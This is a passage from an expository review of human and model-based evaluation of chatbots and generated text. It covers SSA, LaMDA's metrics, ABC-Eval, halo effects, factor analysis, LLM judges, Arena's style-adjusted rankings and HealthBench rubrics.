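| Appropriate | 9.9% | Diverse | 10.1% |
| Specific | 9.6% | Inquisitive | 9.5% |
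| Engaging | 7.5% | Recovers from errors | 9.2% |
| | | Informative | 8.0% |
| | | Consistent | 7.9% |

Each percentage is calculated from a quality's weight w in the fitted model, as e^w divided by the sum of e^w over all the qualities. Ten qualities with no effect would each get 10%, so the right-hand figures don't show that all ten matter. "Interesting" and "engaging" also overlap, and a model can give most of the weight to either one.

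The agreement figures for FED also overstate how much the workers agreed. For 16 of the 18 qualities, each worker's answers correlated with the average answer at between 0.68 and 0.84. But Mehri and Eskenazi first dropped the answer furthest from the average whenever it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five answers is always that far away unless all five are the same, so they dropped an answer every time the workers disagreed.

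The ranking depends on whether people rate single replies or whole conversations. On single replies, Meena scored higher overall than the human speakers, 4.19 to 3.85. On whole conversations, the humans scored higher, 4.60 to 4.11. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a less impressive reply can lead to a better conversation. Their other dataset fits this explanation. Replies that people wrote for the Topical-Chat test averaged 4.80, while the original speakers' replies, written to keep a real conversation going, averaged 4.25. However, the researchers picked the three replies from each FED conversation by hand, so those replies may not be typical.

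### Averaging sense and specificity

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google designed the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) to evaluate their chatbot, Meena. Crowd workers decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. The SSA is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

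The researchers added specificity because a chatbot can make sense by being bland. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but also to dozens of other remarks. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to everything else. Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But they judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. SSA is the average of the two percentages, so DialoGPT scores 51% and GenericBot 35%.

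But very different chatbots can have the same SSA. Suppose chatbot A is sensible at a rate of 0.9 and specific at 0.5, while chatbot B has 0.7 for both. A's average is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70, and B's is (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.70. Since a nonsensical reply can't count as specific, the two rates also determine how many replies of each kind a chatbot gives:

| Chatbot | Specific | Sensible but generic | Nonsensical | SSA |
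|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.70 |
| B (invented) | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Mitsuku | 40% | 32% | 28% | 0.56 |
| Cleverbot | 45% | 23% | 32% | 0.56 |

A is often dull, but B talks nonsense three times as often. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two real chatbots that Adiwardana and colleagues tested, differ in the same way, but by less. In effect, SSA gives 0 points for nonsense, half a point for a generic reply and a full point for a specific one. Replacing nonsense with "I don't know" therefore raises the score as much as replacing "I don't know" with a specific reply. That may suit idle chat, but someone who needs directions would much rather be told "I don't know" than nonsense.

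Across the chatbots tested, SSA correlated closely with how often workers found replies human-like, but it also leaves out qualities that some chatbots aim for. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed for long-term companionship, scored only 31%, although volunteers noticed its empathy and personality. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest adding empathy and humour to the measure in future.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) added several dimensions for judging a later Google chatbot of the same name. One was interestingness, because an answer can be sensible and specific but still useless. For example, someone who asks how to throw a ball could be told to pick it up and then throw it. Another was safety, meaning that a reply breaks no rule on a list covering harm and bias.

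They also added groundedness and informativeness. Both start from the number of replies whose claims about the world are supported by known sources. Groundedness divides this number by the number of replies that make claims about the world, and informativeness divides it by the number of all replies. If a chatbot makes claims in 40 of 100 replies and sources support the claims in 30 of those replies, it scores 75% for groundedness and 30% for informativeness. A chatbot that makes a single, supported claim in 100 replies scores 100% for groundedness and 1% for informativeness.

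Thoppilan and colleagues charted their dialogue model LaMDA's sensibleness, specificity, interestingness, safety, groundedness and informativeness separately, partly so that developers could see from a low score what to fix. Making the model larger generally improved the first three but did little for safety without additional training. The finished model scored higher than crowd workers on interestingness but well below them on safety and groundedness.

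They still combined some dimensions. Their headline quality score averages sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. To choose a reply, LaMDA first discards candidates whose predicted safety is too low, then ranks the rest by this formula, where P is the predicted probability that a reply has the quality:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

With triple weight on the first probability, a safe but plain reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 3.45, while a livelier one with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 3.2. With equal weights, the livelier reply would score higher, at 1.8 against 1.55. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the triple weight because it worked well in practice. They regret merging all their safety rules into one score, since different uses of a chatbot may call for different priorities.

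### How the procedure affects the result

How researchers collect ratings can matter as much as which dimension they measure. In See and colleagues' study, making a chatbot use rarer words raised its interestingness rating by only 0.10 points. But when other workers compared its conversations side by side with those of the version without rarer words, they found the chatbot with rarer words more interesting 75.5% of the time.

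Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five procedures. They tested Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot against a version with no minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version without the final training on dialogue. These are BlenderBot's win rates under four of the procedures:

| Opponent and question | Choosing between replies while chatting | Comparing two transcripts | Marking each reply while chatting | Rating one's own conversation at the end |
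|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length: preference | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller: preference | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training: preference | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| No dialogue training: humanness | 93% | 54% | 62% | 73% |

The procedure changed the margin enormously, but it changed the winner only once, in the comparison with the smaller version, where 49% is effectively a tie. The choice of procedure is therefore unlikely to reverse the result when systems clearly differ, though it could easily do so when they are close.

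Smith and colleagues offer plausible explanations for the patterns. Longer replies stand out when raters see both systems' replies together. A reply that makes little sense is obvious to the person chatting, but someone reading the whole transcript may overlook it.

The 93% for humanness partly reflects the counting method, which excluded the first reply and gave each conversation to whichever system won more of the remaining turns. This magnifies small advantages. A system that independently wins each of five turns with probability 0.7 wins 84% of conversations. Counting every turn equally reduces the 93% to 81%, which is still far above the 54% from transcripts.

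Participants' final ratings also depended more on later replies than on earlier ones. A chatbot that starts badly and recovers may therefore score higher than one that makes the same mistakes at the end.

### Counting behaviours instead of rating qualities

A rater who scores a chatbot's consistency out of 5 has to decide what each score means. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, replaced such scales with ABC-Eval, a set of yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behaviour. Trained raters read a transcript and mark which of 16 behaviours each of the chatbot's replies shows, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong or showing empathy. The score for a behaviour is the percentage of replies that show it.

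In a test of the method, students had 400 conversations with four chatbots and rated their quality. Onlookers then judged the same conversations using ABC-Eval, ratings of each reply, ratings of whole conversations, and side-by-side comparisons. They agreed more about most of ABC-Eval's behaviours than about most of the ratings. The behaviours also predicted the students' quality ratings better, and most of the behaviours closely related to quality added information that the others didn't. Ratings of whole conversations overlapped much more. But ordinary ratings of relevance distinguished the chatbots at least as well as the corresponding behaviours did.

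Common-sense errors were among the best predictors of the students' ratings, while the use of factual knowledge was a poor predictor. The students were chatting about whatever they liked and had little reason to check facts, but someone asking about a medicine would care a great deal whether the answer was accurate.

Counting errors also shows how small error rates add up over a conversation. The chatbots made common-sense errors in about 15–20% of their replies, and a typical conversation had 30 messages, 15 of them from the chatbot. If each reply independently has a 15% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in the conversation is 1 − 0.85^15, or about 91%.

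ABC-Eval has no rule for how many ignored messages are as bad as one contradiction, and some of the behaviours it records, such as changing the subject, can be good or bad. Labelling the final set of behaviours took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight dimensions. Finch and colleagues recommend whole-conversation ratings for measuring overall quality and ABC-Eval for finding particular strengths and weaknesses.

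### Dimensions in 2026

Recent evaluations often keep coherence but add dimensions that fit the system's purpose. For *F-Actor* (2026), 12 computer scientists rated dialogues from speech models on coherence and on faithfulness to a given narrative. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) assessed coherence and whether the model stayed in character. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) concerns users with delusions or in distress, so its raters scored replies for safety and empathy. None of these evaluations had people score fluency separately.

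Recent studies still evaluate single turns and whole conversations separately. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias, three of the authors judged whether each message from a simulated user followed from the conversation so far, and marked which of the chatbot's replies were biased. A language model scored the coherence of the whole conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) combines ratings with counts. Five doctoral students scored conversations for overall consistency and collaborativeness, and marked the turns that showed any of ten unwanted behaviours.

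Some researchers ask people for one overall judgment and have language models score the separate dimensions. In *EthicMind* (2026), people chose the conversation they preferred overall, with instructions to focus on emotional quality and ethical appropriateness. Language models scored four dimensions: respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and specificity and engagement. The human preferences can't show whether the models scored any one of these dimensions correctly.

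*StoryMI* (2026) shows that agreement between human and language model raters can vary by dimension. Both scored therapy-style conversations on six dimensions. Their scores correlated at 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to therapeutic technique. Vague criteria can't explain the low correlation for adherence, because the human raters agreed closely with one another on it (kappa = 0.79).

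## Whether raters' scores measure separate things

Fluency and consistency are different qualities, but raters' scores for them may still carry the same information. If each of 100 summaries got the same score for consistency as for fluency, the consistency scores would add nothing to the fluency scores.

Real correlations are lower than that, partly because the scores contain random error. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than random error. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who apply educational test theory to text evaluation in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, point out that random error keeps two scores from correlating more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If fluency and coherence scores each have a reliability of 0.7, the ceiling is √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.63 then implies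 that the underlying qualities correlate at about 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9. With reliabilities of 0.95, the same 0.63 would imply only about 0.66. So a modest correlation doesn't show that two dimensions are distinct unless the scores are reliable.

### Why two scores rise and fall together

A high correlation has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What would support it |
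|---|---|
| Good systems are good at everything | The correlation survives when different people score each dimension |
| The systems differ enormously in quality | The correlation falls when the very best and worst systems are left out |
| A rater's general impression colours every score (halo) | The correlation is higher when one person gives both scores than when two people give one each |
| Raters can't tell what the definitions mean | The correlation falls when raters get clearer definitions |

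More than one of these can affect the same data. The spread of quality can greatly affect how strongly scores correlate. In the 2006 DUC evaluation, for example, content and coherence were only weakly correlated until the human writers were included. A mix of easy and hard source texts can have a similar effect across individual outputs, as with Simpson's paradox in translation.

Xiao and colleagues recommend detecting a halo with a multitrait-multimethod table, a tool from psychology that lists the correlations between several raters' scores for several qualities. Suppose Anna's fluency scores correlate at 0.65 with Ben's fluency scores, at 0.40 with his coherence scores, and at 0.70 with her own coherence scores. The gap between 0.65 and 0.40 suggests that fluency and coherence are partly distinct. The gap between 0.40 and 0.70 suggests that Anna's overall opinion of each text affects both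 of her scores. When Xiao and colleagues applied their methods to human ratings of summaries, they found that the ratings conflated the dimensions.

Detailed definitions also help raters tell dimensions apart. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edit to texts, such as adding spelling mistakes or reordering sentences, and asked 40 annotators which dimensions each edit should affect. With more detailed definitions, the annotators agreed more with one another and with the researchers' own classification, where the match reached 94.4%. So people can mostly separate the dimensions when someone explains them and the difference between two texts is obvious. Ordinary rating is harder, because a real output may have several faults at once and nobody points them out.

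### The halo effect

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in ratings of people. A judge tends to rate people they like high on every good quality and people they dislike low. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated with those for leadership (0.58), character (0.64) and physique (0.51). The reference site CiteOriginal quotes Thorndike's conclusion that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities".

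Those correlations don't prove the judge was wrong. Intelligent cadets may really have made better leaders, though it is harder to see why they would have had much better physiques. Psychologists later distinguished true halo, where the qualities really go together, from illusory halo, which exists only in the ratings. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the ratings alone, so they have to change how they collect the ratings.

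### Scoring one dimension at a time

Having raters score each dimension in a separate task can reduce a halo. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tried this with three systems that turn facts, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into text. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 outputs per system for informativeness (does it give all the useful facts?), naturalness (could a native speaker have produced it?) and overall quality. Workers gave all three scores together in one version of the experiment and in separate tasks in the other.

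The researchers also compared three scales. One was an ordinary six-point scale. Another was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed number and a worker who finds another sentence twice as good doubles it. RankME, their own method, uses magnitude estimation but has workers rate the systems' outputs relative to one another. These are the correlations, with joint scoring first and separate scoring second:

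| Pair of scores | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.28 → −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 → −0.18 | 0.03 → −0.07 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

Novikova and colleagues conclude that scoring criteria separately minimises the correlations between them. That is true of naturalness and quality, but the correlation between informativeness and quality rose on every scale. Naturalness and informativeness, the only pair that excludes overall quality, were already barely correlated. Naturalness also ended up unrelated to overall quality, which is odd because the question about quality explicitly mentioned grammar and fluency.

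A second difference between the two versions may explain this. Workers who scored naturalness separately didn't see the input facts, while those who scored informativeness and quality did. Seeing the facts may have led workers to judge quality mostly by checking for missing information. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from separating the tasks and how much from hiding the facts.

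The agreement figures are better evidence of a rater effect. With joint scoring on the six-point scale, agreement between workers was only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. If each worker's errors on the two scores had been unrelated, the scores could have correlated at no more than about √(0.07 × 0.02) = 0.04. They correlated at 0.54, so most of the correlation must have come from the workers and not the sentences. Either a halo effect or a mix of generous and harsh workers would produce this pattern.

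Separate scoring also made the ratings more consistent. With RankME, agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness and from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a larger comparison of 20 systems and a baseline, adopted the same design and again hid the facts from workers who judged naturalness.

### When a confident tone hides errors

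Separate scoring can't remove an influence that affects every rater in the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that a text's tone is one such influence. They had crowd workers check language models' answers for ten types of error, including factual errors, irrelevance and inconsistency with the request. A different group gave the answers overall scores from 1 to 5. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did.

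To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Workers correctly rated these misplaced answers lower overall more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though an answer to a different request can still be accurate and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that workers formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

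In a second experiment, the researchers instructed five models to answer in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Workers saw the answers but not the instructions. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves as an expert comparison. These are the percentages of answers marked as containing each type of error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: experts | Inconsistency: workers | Inconsistency: experts |
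|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No style instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the experts found the most. Anyone choosing a style by the workers' scores would have picked the least accurate one. The experts checked only about 60 answers per style, so the rise in their figures from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. But the gap between the workers' 2.2% and the experts' 24.6% for assertive answers is far too large to be chance. The experts had designed the study, so they weren't neutral, but they would have had to invent most of the errors to create that gap.

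The workers' factuality scores therefore partly measured tone. This is a problem for the comparison between Anna and Ben, because if both trust confident writing, they will agree, and their shared mistake will look like a real property of the text. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained raters. Another option, which they didn't test, would be to rewrite each claim in neutral words before anyone checks it.

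### What factor analysis can find

In all these studies, researchers chose the dimensions first and then tested whether raters could separate them. Factor analysis instead derives the dimensions from the ratings. Researchers ask raters many narrow questions about each text and look for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The method then estimates a small number of unobserved qualities, called factors, that could have produced these correlations.

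A question's loading is how strongly it relates to a factor. If two questions depend on the same factor and no other, their correlation should be the product of their loadings. In a study of German translations, "precise–vague" had a loading of 0.947 and "complete–incomplete" 0.822 on the same factor, which implies a correlation of about 0.78. The researchers decide how many factors to keep and what to call them.

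That study is *Quality of Experience of German Machine Translation and Automatic Text Summarization* by Manakhimova, Macketanz and Möller (2025), from the German research centre DFKI. In it, 350 people rated machine translations and 425 rated machine summaries, using about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives. The 45 translations and 40 summaries were chosen to range from good to bad. After dropping pairs that fitted poorly or belonged to several factors, the researchers kept eight pairs and found four factors for each task. The last column gives the nearest common name for each factor.

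| Task and factor | Adjective pairs | Variance explained | Nearest common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: precision | Precise, complete, unambiguous, clear | 53.2% | Clarity |
| Translation: complexity | Simple, direct | 8.4% | Readability |
| Translation: grammaticality | Grammatical | 10.5% | Grammaticality, often part of fluency |
| Translation: transparency | Neat (as opposed to confusing) | 8.0% | Coherence |
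| Summaries: linguistic logic | Precise, complete, coherent, logical | 54.4% | Coherence |
| Summaries: complexity | Simple, straightforward | 14.3% | Readability |
| Summaries: clarity | Unambiguous | 10.6% | Clarity |
| Summaries: predictability | Predictable | 2.6% | Structure |

In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) found no dimension for accuracy, consistency or relevance. They couldn't have, because they told participants to disregard content as far as possible. They interpret "precision" as fidelity at the level of the sentence, but given those instructions, it is safer to read it as precise wording. One summary in their data describes an Austrian poet and hymn writer as the first ambassador of the People's Republic of China. It scored 3.5 out of 6 for logic and 3.9 for clarity, close to the 4.1 and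 3.9 for a plain summary about a main road.

The evidence for four factors is also weaker than it seems. In each task, two of the factors each rest on a single pair of adjectives, so they may be little more than reactions to one word. A four-factor model has 26 adjustable numbers to match the 28 correlations among eight pairs, so a good fit is little evidence for the model. Dropping the pairs that belonged to several factors also made the remaining factors look more separate.

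In both tasks, the first factor accounts for about two thirds of the variance that the four factors explain together. Factor analysis can't show whether this is a halo effect or whether the texts were good or bad in most respects, which is likely when researchers deliberately include very good and very bad ones.

In a follow-up, new participants scored the texts on only the four strongest adjective pairs for each task. Their scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.8, so the scores are repeatable, but they would also be repeatable if they reflected a stable halo effect. The 2026 paper reports the same factor analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds the four scores and an overall score for 77 translations and 77 summaries by language models, but four questions are too few to test whether there are four factors.

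### Whether model judges confuse dimensions

Hu and colleagues used their edits to test language models as judges. This is a more direct test than comparing correlations because each edit is supposed to change only certain qualities. When an edit made a text contradict its source, GPT-3.5's faithfulness score fell by 3.49 points, but its fluency score also fell by 2.80, though the sentences were as fluent as before. Reordering sentences lowered its coherence score by only 0.15. Unlike the human annotators, GPT-3.5 behaved much the same however detailed the definitions were. GPT-4 was better at detecting relevant edits but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. A year later, the review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) still listed such confusion among the main doubts about model judges.

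More recent evidence is mixed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, including versions of Claude and Llama, score student essays. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different dimensions after removing the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity. For six of the cheaper models, asking about each dimension in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

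When models and trained human raters scored the same essays on the same dimensions, the models showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. An initial comparison had suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as the human raters, but it used different essays and dimensions for each. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, because the human figures changed greatly with how the analysis was set up.

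A model judge's agreement with people doesn't show whether it responds to the right quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that a simple predictor using only the surface form of two answers matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test. A model judge could therefore often agree with people without assessing the content.

### Symptoms or ingredients

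Even if researchers knew exactly how the dimensions were correlated, they would still have to decide how the dimensions relate to overall quality. Measurement theorists distinguish two models. In a reflective model, the scores are symptoms of one underlying quality:

score on a dimension = loading × quality + error

In a formative model, the scores are ingredients that together make up quality:

quality = weight₁ × fluency + weight₂ × consistency + …

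If the scores are symptoms of one underlying quality, averaging them makes sense because their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of four scores has an error with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.8 / √4 = 0.4. A halo effect, in which the rater's general impression shifts all four scores together, removes most of this benefit. If the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the separate part about 0.53 (0.6² + 0.53² ≈ 0.8²), the standard deviation for the average is √(0.6² + 0.53² / 4), or about 0.66. Asking the same rater more questions then helps much less than asking more raters, whose impressions differ.

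If the scores are ingredients of quality rather than symptoms of it, they don't need to correlate. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) gives the example of a company's performance, made up of productivity, profitability and market share. Leaving one out changes what "performance" means, whereas leaving out one of several symptoms only makes the measurement noisier. A researcher who treats scores as symptoms might therefore drop a consistency score that is unrelated to the others, while one who treats them as ingredients would have reason to keep it, because it adds the most to what the others already show.

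*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) suggests asking whether the indicators cause the thing being measured or result from it, and whether they are interchangeable. By these tests, the usual dimensions of a text are mostly ingredients of its quality. If an editor corrects a false date in a summary, the summary gets better even though its fluency and coherence stay the same. The dimensions also aren't interchangeable, since replacing a question about consistency with a second question about fluency would count fluency twice. Treating scores as symptoms of one underlying trait suits narrower questions, such as "simple–complicated" and "straightforward–complex", or several raters' scores on one dimension.

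Treating the scores as signs of one general ability can also suit a comparison of systems. A researcher testing whether a new training method produces better writers might treat fluency, coherence and relevance as three signs of the same skill, but someone choosing a summariser for doctors needs to know specifically about false dates. High correlations between the scores don't show that they reflect one skill, because separate ingredients of quality can rise and fall together too. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) adds that even when a single underlying factor fits the data, the separate indicators may be what affects the outcome. For example, a false date misleads a doctor even when the summary is good overall.

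Suppose summary A scores 5 for fluency and 3 for consistency, while summary B scores 3.5 and 4.5. Both average 4. If the two scores measure the same underlying quality equally well, the best estimate is that A and B are equally good, and the differences between their scores are noise that more ratings should reduce. If the scores measure separate parts of overall quality, the differences are real, and A and B tie only because the average weights both parts equally. With three times as much weight on consistency, B scores 4.25 and A scores 3.5. More ratings would make each score more precise but wouldn't show which weights are right. That requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as how long an editor takes to make each summary fit to use.

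## Overall ratings, preference votes and rubric totals for AI assistants

Any single score for an AI assistant's answer depends on how much each quality counts. When raters only choose the better of two answers, each rater decides this privately. With a rubric, which is a list of criteria, whoever wrote it has already decided by assigning each criterion a fixed number of points. Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on both methods.

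### How a vote hides the weights

Suppose Anna and Ben compare two answers to a question about a tax form. Both rate answer A 5 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and answer B 4 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. Anna gives accuracy 80% of the weight, so she votes for A, which scores 4.6 to B's 4.2. Ben weights the two equally, so he votes for B, which scores 4.5 to A's 4.0.

If w is the weight on accuracy, A's score is 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w, and B's is 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w. A therefore wins the vote of anyone who gives accuracy more than two thirds of the weight. If 55% of voters give it less than that, B wins 55% of the votes. The result doesn't show whether voters rated the answers differently or agreed on the ratings but weighted them differently.

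The best-known votes of this kind come from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. In *How It Works*, Arena asks visitors to choose the answer that "best fits your needs" and gives no criteria. One visitor may vote for a correct calculation and another for a friendly tone, and both votes count the same.

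### Estimating the weights

If researchers have dimension scores as well as votes, they can estimate the weights by regression:

log odds that A wins = w₁ × (A's lead in accuracy) + w₂ × (A's lead in clarity)

The computer finds the weights that best predict the votes. If they are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, a one-point lead in accuracy is worth a two-point lead in clarity. Answer A above leads by one point on accuracy and trails by two on clarity, so the model predicts an even split.

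These weights are averages and may not match any individual voter's priorities. If half the voters care only about accuracy and the other half only about clarity, the regression will give the two roughly equal weight. Fitting each rater separately avoids this, as the 2006 DUC summarisation data showed, but it takes many judgments per rater. The regression also can't detect the importance of a quality that hardly varies. If every answer in the data is harmless, harmlessness gets no weight, though most voters would reject a harmful answer. If the same person gives all the scores, a halo effect can also distort the weights.

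Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets illustrate the last problem. Raters score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and helpfulness is the overall judgment. In HelpSteer2 (2024), helpfulness has a correlation above 0.9 with correctness and far lower correlations with complexity and verbosity. Perhaps people find an answer helpful mainly because it is correct, but a halo effect could produce the same correlation.

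MultiPref, a 2024 dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, is better suited to studying disagreement. Two crowd workers and two people with relevant expertise compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall. If they disagree overall but agree on the three dimensions, they probably weigh the dimensions differently or care about something else. If they disagree on truthfulness, somebody has probably got the facts wrong. A researcher with only the overall votes can't tell these cases apart, although the first calls for separate rankings and the second for better fact-checking.

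### How Arena adjusts for style

Arena doesn't collect dimension scores, but a program can measure how long an answer is and how much formatting it uses. In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site added these features to its ranking model, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. The adjusted version adds a term for each style feature:

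log odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁ × (length difference) + γ₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), with lengths measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A gap of 20 tokens gives a difference of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients could be compared.

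Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. This means that between two equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation of the length measure would win about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length, or for something that comes with length.

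These are some of the changes in rank, with ties allowed:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that had tied for sixth place ended up between fourth and eighteenth, while the leader stayed first. With both adjustments, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

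Adjusting scores for length and formatting can also remove differences in substance. LMSYS points out that an answer that works through its reasoning will be longer and may also be more likely to be right. The regression then attributes some of the effect of correctness to length, so a model whose answers are long for good reasons gets too little credit. Some users also want more detail, and for them length is part of what makes an answer good. The adjusted ranking is a useful estimate of how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, but the answers users receive differ in both.

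Tone raises the same difficulty. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model classify the tone of each answer and added tone and emoji counts to the regression. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. It would be a mistake to treat tone as a distraction in those cases, since a rude answer was the correct response to the request.

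### The current rankings

Arena still uses this approach. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the open-source code behind the leaderboards, which adds style features to the Bradley-Terry model. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. The effect of style seems to depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard began using the unadjusted model by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

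Arena collects some votes by turning ordinary chats into comparisons. In May 2026, it added two terms to its statistical model for these votes. One corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that AI models have when earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company. LMArena (2025) had already noticed that Google's Gemini models did better when they continued a conversation with another Gemini model. *SEAL Showdown*, a rival voting site, corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting (Scale AI, *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025). Correcting for an answer's position on the screen is uncontroversial because hardly anyone would want it to affect the score, but correcting for length involves a decision about what counts as quality.

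The style adjustment still makes a large difference for some models. One OpenAI model with about 34,000 votes was 170th on Arena's unadjusted text leaderboard in late October 2026 and 80th on the main, style-adjusted leaderboard in mid-November. An Nvidia model with about 11,500 votes was 63rd on the unadjusted leaderboard and 123rd on the main one. The three weeks between the two rankings account for some of the movement, but neither model's vote count changed much, and new entries could only have pushed the OpenAI model down.

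Large gaps in rank can reflect small differences in votes. Arena's scores follow the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of d points implies a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). In mid-November, the top model scored 1526 and the tenth scored 1497. This 29-point lead implies that, with style held equal, the top model would win only about 54% of comparisons between the two. Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks alongside each model's position, and the range for the model in 24th place was 9th to 50th.

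Developers can also aim for a high score in overall votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several versions of a model on Arena and reported scores selectively, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data let some companies tailor models to it. Selective reporting alone can raise a score. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of ±10 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. In mid-November, 8 points separated 24th place from 13th. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena has labelled its score preliminary until enough new votes come in.

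### Rubric totals

A rubric makes the weights public. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging the answers. The criteria differ from one conversation to the next. Each is worth up to 10 points if it describes something the answer should do, or down to −10 if it describes something harmful or unhelpful. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and OpenAI checked its decisions against physicians' on part of the data. The score for an answer is

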